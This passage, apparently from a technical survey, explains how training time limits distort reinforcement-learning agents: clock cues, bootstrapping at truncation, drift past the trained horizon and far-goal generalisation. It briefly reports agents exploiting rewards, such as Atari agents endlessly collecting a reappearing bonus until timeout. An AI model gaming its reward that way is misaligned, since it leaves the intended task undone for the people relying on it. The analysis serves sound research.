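The two rules give different results when the robot's speed or starting point changes. If the robot uses distance and moves at half its usual speed, it covers only 15 metres in 300 steps and never dives. At twice its usual speed it dives at step 150, and if it starts ten metres further along, it dives at step 200. In a run of 1,000 steps it dives at 30 metres. An observer who checked only whether the policy tracked elapsed time would find that it didn't, and might conclude that the robot had trouble with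 that stretch of ground.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent trained on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* had learned to depend on such cues. The agent learned from the screen image and earned reward for moving to the right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner, as well as clouds and other background objects that slide past as the character advances.

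They then trained an agent on the scoreboard alone, with the rest of the screen hidden. It still reached the full training reward of 5,000, so the changing numbers were enough to play the training levels. They also trained agents on the normal image with the scoreboard blacked out and tested them on 11 unseen levels. The average score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40. These gains are modest, and the agents still scored far below their training reward, so the timer was only one of several things that did not carry over to new levels.

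Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named the general mechanism *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*. As an agent settles on one way of doing a task, it keeps encountering the same situations. Features that have no fixed connection then always occur together, so the network can rely on an incidental feature in place of the one that matters.

Their formal definition compares two quantities. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the network uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some state and action,

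$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in the prediction of the next state. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent reaches $\Phi(s)$ by its usual route. On the right, "do" means that someone sets $\Phi(s)$ by hand and allows every state compatible with it, including those that the policy never visits.

In Watch the Time, one of their examples, an agent walks through a grid from a fixed start to a goal, losing 0.1 whenever it steps on a pink cell. It observes its location and the step number. If it acts at random, only its location predicts the reward. Once it always follows the best route, the step number determines its location, so the policy can choose every move from the step number alone. An agent that does this makes every later turn one cell too soon if something blocks it for a single step. The researchers constructed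 this example without running an experiment, but they based it on the results of Song and colleagues.

Their experiments used other features. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The correct goal gives a reward of +1 and the wrong one gives −1. An agent that always takes one path for green and another for purple can forget the signal, because its location shows which colour it saw. The researchers trained agents with PPO and tested them in a maze with ice in the middle, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other. Returns in the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the policy settled into taking the same path for each colour.

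Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, did well in both mazes when the store held 100,000 steps. With only 10,000 steps they deteriorated, because the store soon held little but the latest routine. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also kept it from deteriorating in this maze. Random actions were not enough in another task, where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door. All the test environments were small grids, and Suau and colleagues do not settle how far the phenomenon extends to realistic environments.

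Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proposes that the problem depends partly on how a policy-gradient method weights its updates. It can use the estimated return from an action or the *advantage*, which is that return minus the value of the state. Suau proved that the advantage contains the factor $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability of that state and action given what the network uses of the state. Updates for routine situations therefore shrink relative to those for rare ones. In three simple environments, agents that used the advantage coped with departures from their usual path, while agents that used the plain return did not. Using the advantage cannot be a complete remedy, since PPO normally does so and still failed in the earlier experiments. Suau also reports that the batch size and the method of normalising advantages can change what the network learns to rely on.

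These remedies vary the agent's path, which weakens the correlation between time and distance. They do not help with an elapsed-time clock, because the fixed limit, rather than the policy, makes the clock reading correlate with the end of the episode. However randomly the agent moves during training, step 10 is still the last step of every 10-step episode. Only changing the limit itself, for example by drawing it at random for each episode, can break that correlation.

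### Testing for the fault

A direct test is to hold the state fixed, change the clock reading and see whether the action changes. Suau and colleagues used a test of this form on the Frozen T-Maze, where the input in question was the coloured signal. They took the agent's recent observations, switched the signal from green to purple, left everything else alone and passed both versions through the policy network. They measured the difference between the two sets of action probabilities, $p$ and $q$, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

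$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

Repeating this at several points in training showed how the habit formed. At first the signal had almost no influence anywhere. After 10,000 steps it mattered a lot in the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose its goal. By 100,000 steps it no longer mattered there, only at the start.

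To test how an agent responds to a clock, the tester would keep it in one state and vary the clock reading. An agent that has learned the Last Moment problem with an elapsed-time clock might jump from A with probability 0.01 at reading 3 and 0.99 at reading 10. The divergence of the second set of probabilities from the first is about 4.5, which is very large given that only the clock reading changed.

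Whether such a difference is a fault depends on the task. If the deadline is part of the task, the action should change near the end, but only when the remaining-time reading is below the turnpike integer, which is 2 in this problem. A different action at a reading of 7 would be a mistake under any deadline. If the limit existed only in training and the task continues past it, the clock should never affect the action.

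The test is harder when the clock is not a separate input. With a recurrent network, the tester can keep the agent in the same situation for different numbers of steps and compare its actions, or replace its memory with one recorded at another time. If the agent may be judging time by distance travelled, the tester can add a constant to its position and leave the joint angles and speeds unchanged.

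An edited input can mislead the tester if it describes something that never occurs, such as a robot 30 metres from its start on the first step, because the network may react to the unusual combination and not to the time it implies. The tester can avoid this by starting the simulation from a state that can occur, for example one reached by holding the robot still for 50 steps. A policy may also rely on several cues. If clock and distance both indicate the same moment, changing only one may have little effect, so the tester should change each separately and then both together.

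## Value estimates that stop at the time limit

A policy that can't observe the time can't save a move such as a dive for the last step, but a training limit can still distort the value estimates it learns from. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as the real end of the task, it counts no reward after that point and undervalues actions whose rewards come later.

### The target for the last step

Suppose the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives the reward $r$. A one-step algorithm then shifts its estimate $V(s)$ towards a target $y$:

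$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

The usual mistake is to treat a time limit as a true termination and leave the estimated value of the next state out of the learning target. Partial-episode bootstrapping, the correction that Pardo and colleagues propose, includes that value. The environment still resets, but the algorithm does not learn from the transition between the last state of one episode and the first state of the next.

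For the robot that earns 1 point per step and never falls, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 200$, the value without a time limit is 100 at every step. Counting only the rewards up to the cut-off underestimates this, giving 86.6 at the first step and 9.6 with ten steps left.

A clockless estimator has to give one number for all 200 steps, because the robot's state looks the same throughout. If it learns from complete returns, it settles on their average, 57.1. If it learns from one-step updates, one target in 200 is 1 and the others are $1 + 0.99V$, so it settles where

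$$V = \frac{199}{200}(1 + 0.99V) + \frac{1}{200} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.995 \times 0.99} \approx 66.9.$$

A discount factor of 0.985 with no time limit would give the same estimate, so the cut-off acts as unintended extra discounting. The table lists the estimates for other training limits. With partial-episode bootstrapping, every target is $1 + 0.99V$ and the estimate is 100 in every row.

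| Training limit $T$ | Rewards up to the cut-off, from the first step | Clockless, complete returns | Clockless, one-step updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5 | 21.8 | 33.6 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 57.1 | 66.9 |
| 300 | 95.1 | 68.6 | 75.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 90.1 | 91.0 |

### The change in PPO

PPO is an actor-critic method, which means that it trains a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic) together. It judges each action by its advantage, and usually estimates the advantage by working backwards through the stored steps:

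$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,(1 - d_t^{\text{term}})\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1 - d_t)\,A_{t+1}$$

Here $d_t^{\text{term}}$ is 1 only if the task ended at that step, and $d_t$ is 1 if the episode stopped for any reason. $\lambda$, often 0.95, controls how far later prediction errors influence the advantages of earlier actions. $d_t$ has to stop the sum at every reset because $A_{t+1}$ belongs to a different episode. A program that also uses $d_t$ in place of $d_t^{\text{term}}$ removes the next state's value at time limits.

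Pardo and colleagues made only two changes to a standard PPO program. They removed the Gym add-on that reported time limits as endings and kept the last state's value in the advantage calculation. PPO programs already do something similar when they pause an unfinished episode to update the networks. At such a pause, *rl-triton* starts the backward sum from zero, and if the time limit falls on the same step, the truncation rule takes precedence.

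In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.95$, the uncorrected estimate settles near 65. Each ordinary step then has a $\delta$ of about +0.35, and the last step has one of about −64. The backward sum spreads this penalty over earlier actions, so an action taken eleven steps before the cut-off has an advantage of about −30, even though it did nothing to cause the cut-off. If all actions are equally common near the end, these penalties are only noise, but the noise is large.

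Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the error in a different place, by adding the critic's prediction of future reward to the reward on steps where time ran out. They found that the widely used Stable-Baselines library did not distinguish running out of time from other endings, and that many programs avoided the problem by assuming that time ran out only on the last step of a batch. That assumption did not hold in their set-up. Each simulated robot contributed 24 steps to a batch, while its episode could last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so the limit could fall anywhere in a batch.

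### When the error changes the action

An agent chooses by comparing values, so an error that lowers all of them equally does not affect its choice. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) splits the value of a state into the average reward per step divided by $1 - \gamma$, which is the same for every state, and a part that varies between states. Only the second part helps to improve the policy. In the worked example, the constant part makes up the whole value of 100, so an estimate of 67 leads to the same behaviour.

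The error matters when one action lets the task continue longer than another. Suppose one door gives a reward of 80 and ends the task, while another leads to a room that gives 1 at every step. The room is worth 100 with no limit and 86.6 over 200 steps, so it is the better choice in both cases. An agent without a clock that uses uncorrected one-step updates values the room at about 67, so it takes the 80.

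When rewards are negative, the uncorrected estimate is too high rather than too low. If leaving gives a reward of −80 and staying gives −1 per step forever, for a discounted total of −100, the agent should leave. The uncorrected estimate for staying is −67, so the agent stays. This estimate leaves out the penalties after the time limit, which continue when the policy is in use.

Pardo and colleagues showed an agent learning the wrong choice in a small grid with the same rewards and penalty per move as the corridor with two exits. The goals worth 50 and 20 were in opposite corners, episodes lasted at most three steps, and the agent started in a random cell. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and kept the estimates in a table instead of a network. Without the correction, the agent headed for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time, whereas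 with the correction it always headed for the goal worth 50.

Their formula for the uncorrected values explains the first result. The value of a cell more than one move from a goal includes the next cell's value only two times in three, because one step in three is the last. The goal worth 50 is then valued at 31.3 from two moves away, 19.7 from three and 12.0 from four, while the correct values are 47.5, 46.0 and 44.6. An agent four moves from the larger goal and next to the smaller one, which is worth 19 from there, therefore takes the smaller goal when it should head for the larger one.

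The same mistake occurs when something other than a timer stops the episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert stops the robot when it goes wrong, and the robot learns to avoid being stopped while staying close to its original policy. When the algorithm treated the stop as a real ending, the robot needed fewer interventions even with the penalty for them set to zero, but it abandoned its original policy and its success rate collapsed. This happened because the robot lost every later reward when it was stopped, and that loss outweighed everything else. The method therefore treats the stop as a truncation, which changes the target from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$, where $e$ marks an intervention.

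### A truck on an endless road

In *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018) trained a simulated truck to change lanes on a three-lane motorway among eight other vehicles. Each episode covered 800 metres, but they wanted a policy for a road of any length. They therefore gave the network no information about the truck's position in the episode, and they left the last experience of each successful episode out of the memory that DQN learns from. As a result, every stored step except a crash led to another state with its own estimated value.

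In a one-step method, dropping the last step gives the same estimates as partial-episode bootstrapping but uses slightly less data. The truck made one decision per second and could drive at most 25 metres per second, so an episode took at least 32 steps, and the method discarded no more than one step in 32. Dropping the last step would not help an algorithm that learns from complete returns, because the returns from earlier steps would still stop at the cut-off.

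Treating the time limit as an ending could make the truck much less cautious. The truck earned up to 1 point per step, and a crash gave −10 and ended the episode. At full speed with $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless road is worth 100 points, so a crash loses about 110. If the last step of a 32-step episode counted as an ending, one-step updates would estimate the road's value at about 24, and a crash would lose about 34. The truck would then accept roughly three times the risk of a crash for the same gain in speed.

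The best version of the network controlled both speed and lane changes. It finished all 1,000 test episodes without a collision and scored 10% above a standard driver model, mostly by driving faster. Hoel and colleagues did not train a version that kept the last experience, and their test roads were also 800 metres long. Their results therefore show that a network trained with this method can drive well, but not how much the method helped.

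### Training on short episodes and testing on long ones

Pardo and colleagues tested policies far beyond the trained limit, using PPO with $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten random seeds per task. In one experiment, they trained Hopper and Walker, a two-legged simulated robot, on episodes of at most 300 steps and evaluated them on episodes of up to a million. They compared PPO with the correction, PPO without it, and PPO without it but with the usual 1,000-step training limit. The corrected version did significantly better, so short training episodes were enough once the algorithm handled the cut-off properly.

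The score in this comparison was the discounted sum of rewards. For a robot with steady rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after step 500 contributes less than 1% of that sum, so a good score does not show that the robot stays up for a million steps. Another run gives better evidence of endurance. A Hopper trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, which is 5,000 times the training limit and about two hours of simulated time. Pardo and colleagues do not say how many of their agents did this.

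The cube-pushing task used 50-step training episodes and 1,000-step tests. It has a more direct measure of performance, the number of targets reached. The agent earned 1 point per target and nothing for getting closer, so in most training episodes the second reward would have come after the cut-off. The corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one, probably because only the corrected agent had learned the value of a good position for the next push.

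The correction also changed the explanation of an earlier result. Zhang and Sutton found in 2017 that a large memory of past experience can badly slow learning. One of their tests was a grid with a fixed start and goal, a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the slowdown over 30 seeds, then added bootstrapping at the time limit, after which learning was much faster and the size of the memory made almost no difference.

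The cause is the stored steps where time ran out. Without correction, such a step has a target of −1, the same as a step that reaches the goal, so an ordinary cell where time once ran out looks as if it were next to the goal. As the policy changes, time runs out in different places, but a large memory keeps the old, misleading steps for longer.

### How much the correction is worth

Other researchers disagree about the size of the benefit at longer limits. Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal with and without the correction on flat and rough ground. With it, the critic's errors were much smaller and the total reward was about 10% to 20% higher, though learning could still succeed without it. *Learning to Locomote* also reports significant improvements, especially for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others.

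For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, including Ant and HalfCheetah, while varying over 50 design choices. Special handling of the time limit did not seem to affect performance. They thought this was probably because the limit was as long as 1,000 steps, and concluded that special handling is unnecessary when the limit is large.

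The worked example partly supports them, since the estimate is 9% too low at a limit of 1,000 steps and 33% too low at 200. But the length of the limit can't be the whole explanation, because the other two studies also used 1,000-step episodes. The learning algorithm probably matters too. *Learning to Locomote* describes the correction for a method that learns action values from one-step targets, so an error at the cut-off passes from state to state. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead used methods that learn from longer stretches of fresh experience.

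Andrychowicz and colleagues also scored each policy only by its average return over episodes in the same environments, so they would not have noticed a policy that failed at step 1,001. The correction takes so little work that there is no good reason to leave it out for a policy that has to run past its trained limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the correction as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

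### Endings that should stay endings

Bootstrapping at the time limit is wrong when the task really ends there. Rudin and colleagues had needed it to train walking at a commanded speed, which has no natural end. In later work with ANYmal, they removed it from the same PPO program because the new task ended with a countdown, which both the policy and the critic received. Training became more stable, but they also shortened the episodes and doubled the number of steps per update, and they do not separate the effects of the three changes.

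One would expect instability if the correction stayed. No step begins in a state with no time left, so the critic never gets a training target for that state. Any value it predicts there is a guess, and bootstrapping would add that guess to the reward for arriving at the target.

A fall can also be a real ending or an ordinary event, depending on what happens next. Wan and colleagues trained simulated robots with no time limit. Each fall incurred a penalty of 10, and the robot then restarted. One version of the training treated the fall as an ending, while the other treated it as an ordinary step and counted the rewards after the restart. They then ran the policies for 10,000 steps with restarts allowed.

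With soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, the humanoid whose value estimates included later rewards earned 8.01 points per step, while the other earned 6.16. It also fell about 164 times, compared with 1.4 for the other. If a simulator stands the robot up again for a small penalty, the policy that falls often is better. If nobody will pick the robot up, the designer must make a fall a termination.

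### Where the last state's value comes from

Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with a prediction, and the prediction can be wrong. Pardo and colleagues write the value of a state at step $t$ as

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v(S_T) \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

where $S_T$ is the state at the cut-off. An error in $v(S_T)$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ for each step back from the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 200$, an error of 50 points in the last state's value becomes an error of 45 with ten steps left and 6.7 at the first step. With $T = 50$, it is still 30 at the first step.

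The algorithm can correct this error only if the last state of one episode, or a similar state, appears earlier in another. Hopping meets this condition because a robot with a steady gait has much the same posture and speed at step 200 as at step 100. Some other tasks do not. For example, if every episode starts in the same place and some region is 200 steps away, the agent reaches that region only as time runs out. If the values are stored in a table, the initial value for that region would never change. A neural network would extrapolate from the states it was trained on, so it might assign a value of 100 to the edge of a cliff if the robot had walked there safely.

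Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend sufficiently random starting states. In their grid, such starts let the value of the goal with a reward of 50 spread from cell to cell, even though no episode lasted more than three steps.

Another option is to simulate further and rely less on prediction. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) runs episodes past the nominal limit $T$ to a later step $T^{\text{ext}}$, chosen so that the rewards still missing are worth at most a tolerance $\tau$:

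$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,T^{\text{ext}} - T}}{1 - \gamma} \le \tau$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 1 point, this takes 459 extra steps. An episode of 200 steps would grow to 659, more than three times the simulation, and the agent would lose some of the variety that short episodes provide.

Removing resets altogether can reduce performance further. Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on five tasks without resets, then on versions that returned the agent to a starting state at random, with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per step. They ran each algorithm ten times for three million steps. For SAC, random resets improved the final reward per step, measured relative to a random policy, by 150% on a modified Ant, 201% on a humanoid learning to stand up and 1,384% on a swimming robot. They made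 little or no difference for most algorithms on two robot-arm tasks. The comparison favours resets somewhat, because the researchers used the best of three reset rates.

Resets helped partly because they freed agents that had got stuck. Without them, the humanoid spent long periods in a few low postures that it could have left but did not. The algorithm treated each reset as an ordinary step rather than the end of the task, and continued to count the rewards that followed.

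## States, clock readings and goals outside the trained range

Accurate value estimates lead to good actions only in situations similar to those in training. Past the trained limit $T$, a policy may encounter postures, clock readings or distant goals that no training episode contained. The network still outputs an action, but training never tested whether that action works.

### Errors that add up

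Suppose a robot walks along the middle of a corridor, and each step pushes it 1 millimetre to the left. If $e_t$ is its distance from the centre line after $t$ steps, in millimetres, then

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + 1$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the existing error that remains after the policy's correction. With $\rho = 0.95$, the error levels off at $1/(1 - 0.95) = 20$ millimetres. With $\rho = 1$ the policy corrects nothing, so the error is 1 metre after 1,000 steps and 2 metres after 2,000. If the walls are 2 metres from the centre line, the robot walks into one at step 2,000.

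If episodes stop after 1,000 steps and reward depends only on forward progress, a policy that corrects its course receives the same reward as one that doesn't, so training does not favour it. Partial-episode bootstrapping does not help, because no episode comes within a metre of the wall. Starting some episodes that close to the wall would help.

The error per step can also grow. As the robot leaves the states it trained on, the network's actions become less reliable, which pushes the robot further from those states. A drift too small to notice for 1,000 steps can then speed up.

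A policy that never drifts can still fail through rare accidents. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step, about 90% of runs survive 1,000 steps, but only 37% survive 10,000. The later steps contain nothing unfamiliar, so a better score at the trained limit would reliably indicate better endurance. If the policy does drift, even a perfect score at the trained limit gives no information about how it will perform at step 2,000.

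### A robot that settles into a stance

A policy controlling a simulated hopping robot ran far past its time limit. In *Learning Stabilizing Control Policies for a Tensegrity Hopper with Augmented Random Search* (Kurenkov, Hamed and Savin, 2020), the task was to stay standing on a single point after a fall from 1 metre. The robot is a tensegrity structure, in which cables under tension hold rigid parts in place, and eight cables connect a leg to a frame.

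The policy earned reward for each step in which the leg and the frame stayed within set angles, and the episode ended if either went outside them. The time limit was 20,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 1,000 decisions per second.

The policy had no clock and no memory. At each step it multiplied 44 numbers, describing the cables and the position and velocity of the robot's nodes, by a matrix of learned weights. This gave the change in each cable's target length. The training method, Augmented Random Search, tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that raise the total reward of an episode. The time limit could not distort value estimates because this method doesn't use them.

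The best policy kept the robot standing for up to ten minutes, 30 times the trained limit. Kurenkov and colleagues observed that the robot always converged to a particular set of states in successful runs, and concluded that it could then stand indefinitely.

Let $C$ be a set of states in which the robot is standing. If the policy always moves the robot from a state in $C$ to another state in $C$, then a robot that enters $C$ at step 5,000 is still in $C$ at step 5 million. The trained limit has to be long enough for the robot to reach $C$, but it can be much shorter than the deployment horizon.

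Ten minutes of standing is good evidence that such a set exists but doesn't prove it, because a very slow drift could take longer to show. A push or a worn cable could also move a real robot out of the set. Kurenkov and colleagues do not say how many runs lasted ten minutes. They found that the policy coped with falls from as low as 0.1 metres, although it had trained only on falls from 1 metre. They attribute this to the robot being able to move straight into the stance it learned in training when it falls from a lower height.

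A steady gait can have the same property, which is probably why the Hopper that Pardo and colleagues trained on 200-step episodes could keep hopping for a million steps. A walking robot never returns to the same place, however, so its inputs can settle only if they exclude its position. Hoel and colleagues left the truck's position out of the inputs for a similar reason.

A designer can look for drift before deployment by comparing the states in the third quarter of each training episode with those in the last quarter. If they differ, the robot has not settled. A longer simulated run is a better test and usually takes little compute.

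### Taking over from another agent

How well a policy performs outside its usual states depends on how much it learned beyond them. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) measured this by having one trained agent control a simulated robot for part of an episode before a separately trained agent took over.

The experiment used ten agents for each combination of four algorithms and four robots, all trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. Each agent ran 200 episodes, and five states were taken from each of the 100 episodes with the highest return. The same agent and others then continued from those states. An agent failed if the simulator ended the episode before a set number of steps had passed, for example because the robot fell. The table gives the average failure rates for SAC and PPO when the state came from the same agent or from another agent trained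 with the same algorithm.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, another agent's states | PPO, own states | PPO, another agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The starting states were manageable, since the agent that produced them almost always continued without trouble. Lan and colleagues observed that each humanoid agent balanced by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that took over from another had to change to its own posture without falling. Ant has four legs and rarely falls in any posture.

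The Walker agents trained with PPO never fell when started from their own states, but fell from 70% of one another's. A policy can thus be completely stable from its own states and still be unable to recover from an unfamiliar but harmless posture. Humanoid agents trained to withstand small errors in their observations still failed from 77% of one another's states.

These figures show that a policy can perform much worse outside familiar states, but they do not measure how often it leaves those states or what happens after step $T$. No agent in the experiment ran past 1,000 steps, and another agent's posture may be much further from the familiar ones than any state a policy would drift into.

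Lan and colleagues also tested whether the critic's values could warn of failure. On the humanoid, SAC agents assigned an average value of 103 to states from which they later failed, 305 to states they survived, and 590 to states from their own trajectories. On Hopper, the averages for failure and survival were 337 and 355, too close to give a useful warning. The critic was trained on the same episodes as the policy, so its estimates in unfamiliar states are also extrapolations.

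One proposed remedy, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, sometimes starts a training episode from a state the agent visited earlier in training, chosen using the agent's value estimates. This cut SAC's failure rate to less than a third in most settings, without extra interaction with the environment. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any saved state.

The same idea could be used to train a policy on states that occur later than its time limit. An episode that starts from a state saved at step 900, with a fresh limit of 1,000 steps, includes states up to 1,900 steps from the original start. In the corridor example, such an episode would bring the drifting robot close to the wall.

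### Atari games without a time cap

Agents that play Atari games are the standard example of performance that depends on the time allowed. Most researchers cap a game at 30 minutes of play, and some cap it at five. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued for removing the cap. They trained two successors of DQN, Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, and scored them on 58 games, using a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record.

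| Time allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Six times as much playing time raised Rainbow's median score across games by only about a tenth, probably because the agent usually lost its last life, or stopped scoring, well before the cap. The mean rose much more because of a few games in which the agent never dies and its score grows with the time allowed. Without a limit such a score would be infinite, so Toromanoff and colleagues counted it as 200%. Rainbow-IQN achieved such a score in *Asteroids* in all five training runs, while Rainbow never did.

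They also trained the agents with only a nominal limit of 100 hours, so the agents could practise late play. The results show how much such agents gain from extra time, but not how an agent trained under a five-minute cap would play in its second hour. Testing that would require applying the cap only in training.

An agent can settle into a set of states where it survives but achieves little. In *Bank Heist*, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and kept collecting it until the game timed out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar loops in *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*. Such an agent can survive indefinitely, and a longer horizon only increases the shortfall.

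Long runs also exposed faults in the game software. *BattleZone* consistently reached a state in which more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. In *Asterix*, the emulator gave a reward of −1 million whenever the score reached 1 million, so an agent playing almost perfectly appeared to collapse. Toromanoff and colleagues dealt with the first fault by ending any game that went five minutes without a reward. A fall in score late in a long run can come from the environment, so testers should check for this before blaming the policy.

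### Clock readings above the trained range

How a network responds to an elapsed-time reading above $T$ depends on its architecture. Many networks consist of units that output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it. If the clock reading keeps growing while the other inputs stay fixed, the units eventually stop crossing their thresholds, and the network's output then changes linearly with the reading.

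Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot's clock input is the number of elapsed steps divided by $T$, so it runs from 0 to 1 in training. The robot has learned to lean forward in the last 2% of the episode, and one unit in its network adds

$$150 \times \max(0,\; c - 0.98)$$

degrees of lean at the clock reading $c$. At the end of a training episode, this adds 3 degrees. If the run continues to 1.1 times the trained limit, it adds 18 degrees, and at twice the limit it adds 153, which would put the robot on its head. The final move continues to grow after its moment has passed.

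A policy with no final move can still go wrong at clock readings outside the trained range. If the clock never mattered in training, nothing pushed its influence on the output to exactly zero. If that influence grows linearly and shifts the output by 1% of its range between readings of 0 and 1, it shifts the output by 10% at a reading of 10. Networks whose units level off at high inputs limit this effect.

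Capping the clock reading at 1 keeps the input within its trained range, but the policy then acts as if every step were the last. Freezing it at a moderate value, as Rudin and colleagues did with ANYmal, is usually better. Leaving the clock out is the most reliable solution for a task with no deadline.

### Reaching far goals after training on near ones

Some policies receive a goal, such as a place to reach, as an input. If the goal is further away than any in training, the policy needs more steps than any training episode lasted, and its input is an unfamiliar combination of state and goal. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *horizon generalisation* for success at distant goals after training on near ones, and work out when it must occur.

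Their argument relies on a distance $d(s, g)$ from a state $s$ to a goal $g$, which reflects how long the trip takes. The distance may differ in the two directions, since climbing a hill can take longer than coming down. It must obey the triangle inequality,

$$d(s, g) \le d(s, w) + d(w, g),$$

which means that a detour through a third state $w$ is never shorter than the best direct route. A distance with these properties is a *quasimetric*. If $w$ lies on a shortest route, the two sides are equal, and $w$ is a waypoint.

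A policy is *planning-invariant* if it takes the same action whether its input is the final goal or a waypoint on the way there:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w).$$

A policy may do just as well without a planner that breaks the trip into stages. Myers and colleagues proved that a policy can have this property if it always takes the action that minimises a quasimetric distance to the goal.

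Suppose that such a policy acts optimally from every state for every goal less than 10 steps away, and is given a goal 16 steps away. A waypoint lies 8 steps along the shortest route. The waypoint is within the trained range, so the policy's action towards it is optimal. By planning invariance, the policy takes the same action when given the far goal, and that action is optimal for the far goal too because the waypoint is on the shortest route. One step later the goal is 15 steps away, and the same argument applies at each step until the goal is within range.

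The policy is therefore optimal for goals up to twice the trained range. Applying the same argument to the doubled range extends this to four times the trained range, then eight times, and so on. After ten doublings, a range of 10 steps becomes more than 10,000.

### Why it is not automatic

Without planning invariance, a policy that succeeds at near goals can still fail at far ones. The proof constructs a policy that acts optimally for every goal up to $H$ steps away and takes a wrong action for one goal at $H + 1$. In a corridor, for example, a policy could go right for any goal one to ten cells to the right but go left for a goal eleven cells to the right. This policy would act optimally throughout training if training used only the nearer goals. The training data therefore can't rule it out, so the network or the algorithm must be designed to do so.

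Value learning with bootstrapping can learn trips longer than the training time limit, at least when the estimates are in a table, because it builds the value of a long trip from the values of shorter ones. Pardo and colleagues' agent did this in a grid with two goals.

Besides planning invariance, the theorem requires the policy to succeed at near goals from every state. Myers and colleagues exclude states that training never visited. Their result concerns new pairs of familiar starts and goals, so it does not apply when the policy drifts into unfamiliar states. For example, a planning-invariant policy that has learned every short trip in a building can cross the whole building, but the theorem does not cover the street outside.

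A trained network also loses some accuracy at each doubling. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of success that remains when the distance to the goal doubles. If a policy always succeeds within its trained range and $\eta = 0.8$, it succeeds 51% of the time at eight times that range. With $\eta = 0.5$, the figure is 12.5%. Myers and colleagues add up the success rates over all distances, in units of the trained range, and call the total the policy's reach. In the worst case it is

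$$1 + \eta(2-1) + \eta^2(4-2) + \eta^3(8-4) + \dots = 1 + \frac{\eta}{1 - 2\eta}$$

for $\eta$ below one half, and infinite from one half upwards. With $\eta = 0.1$ the reach is 1.125, barely more than that of a policy that fails at every goal outside its range. An infinite reach sounds better than it is, though. It means that the success rate falls slowly enough for the sum to grow without end, and a policy with $\eta = 0.5$ still fails at almost all very distant goals.

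### Experiments in mazes and with simulated robots

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea in a small maze. They collected 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, and only 14% of pairs of cells had a walk leading from one to the other. They used these walks to estimate the travel time between cells, then let a policy choose moves that reduced the estimated time to the goal. The policy did worse on more distant goals.

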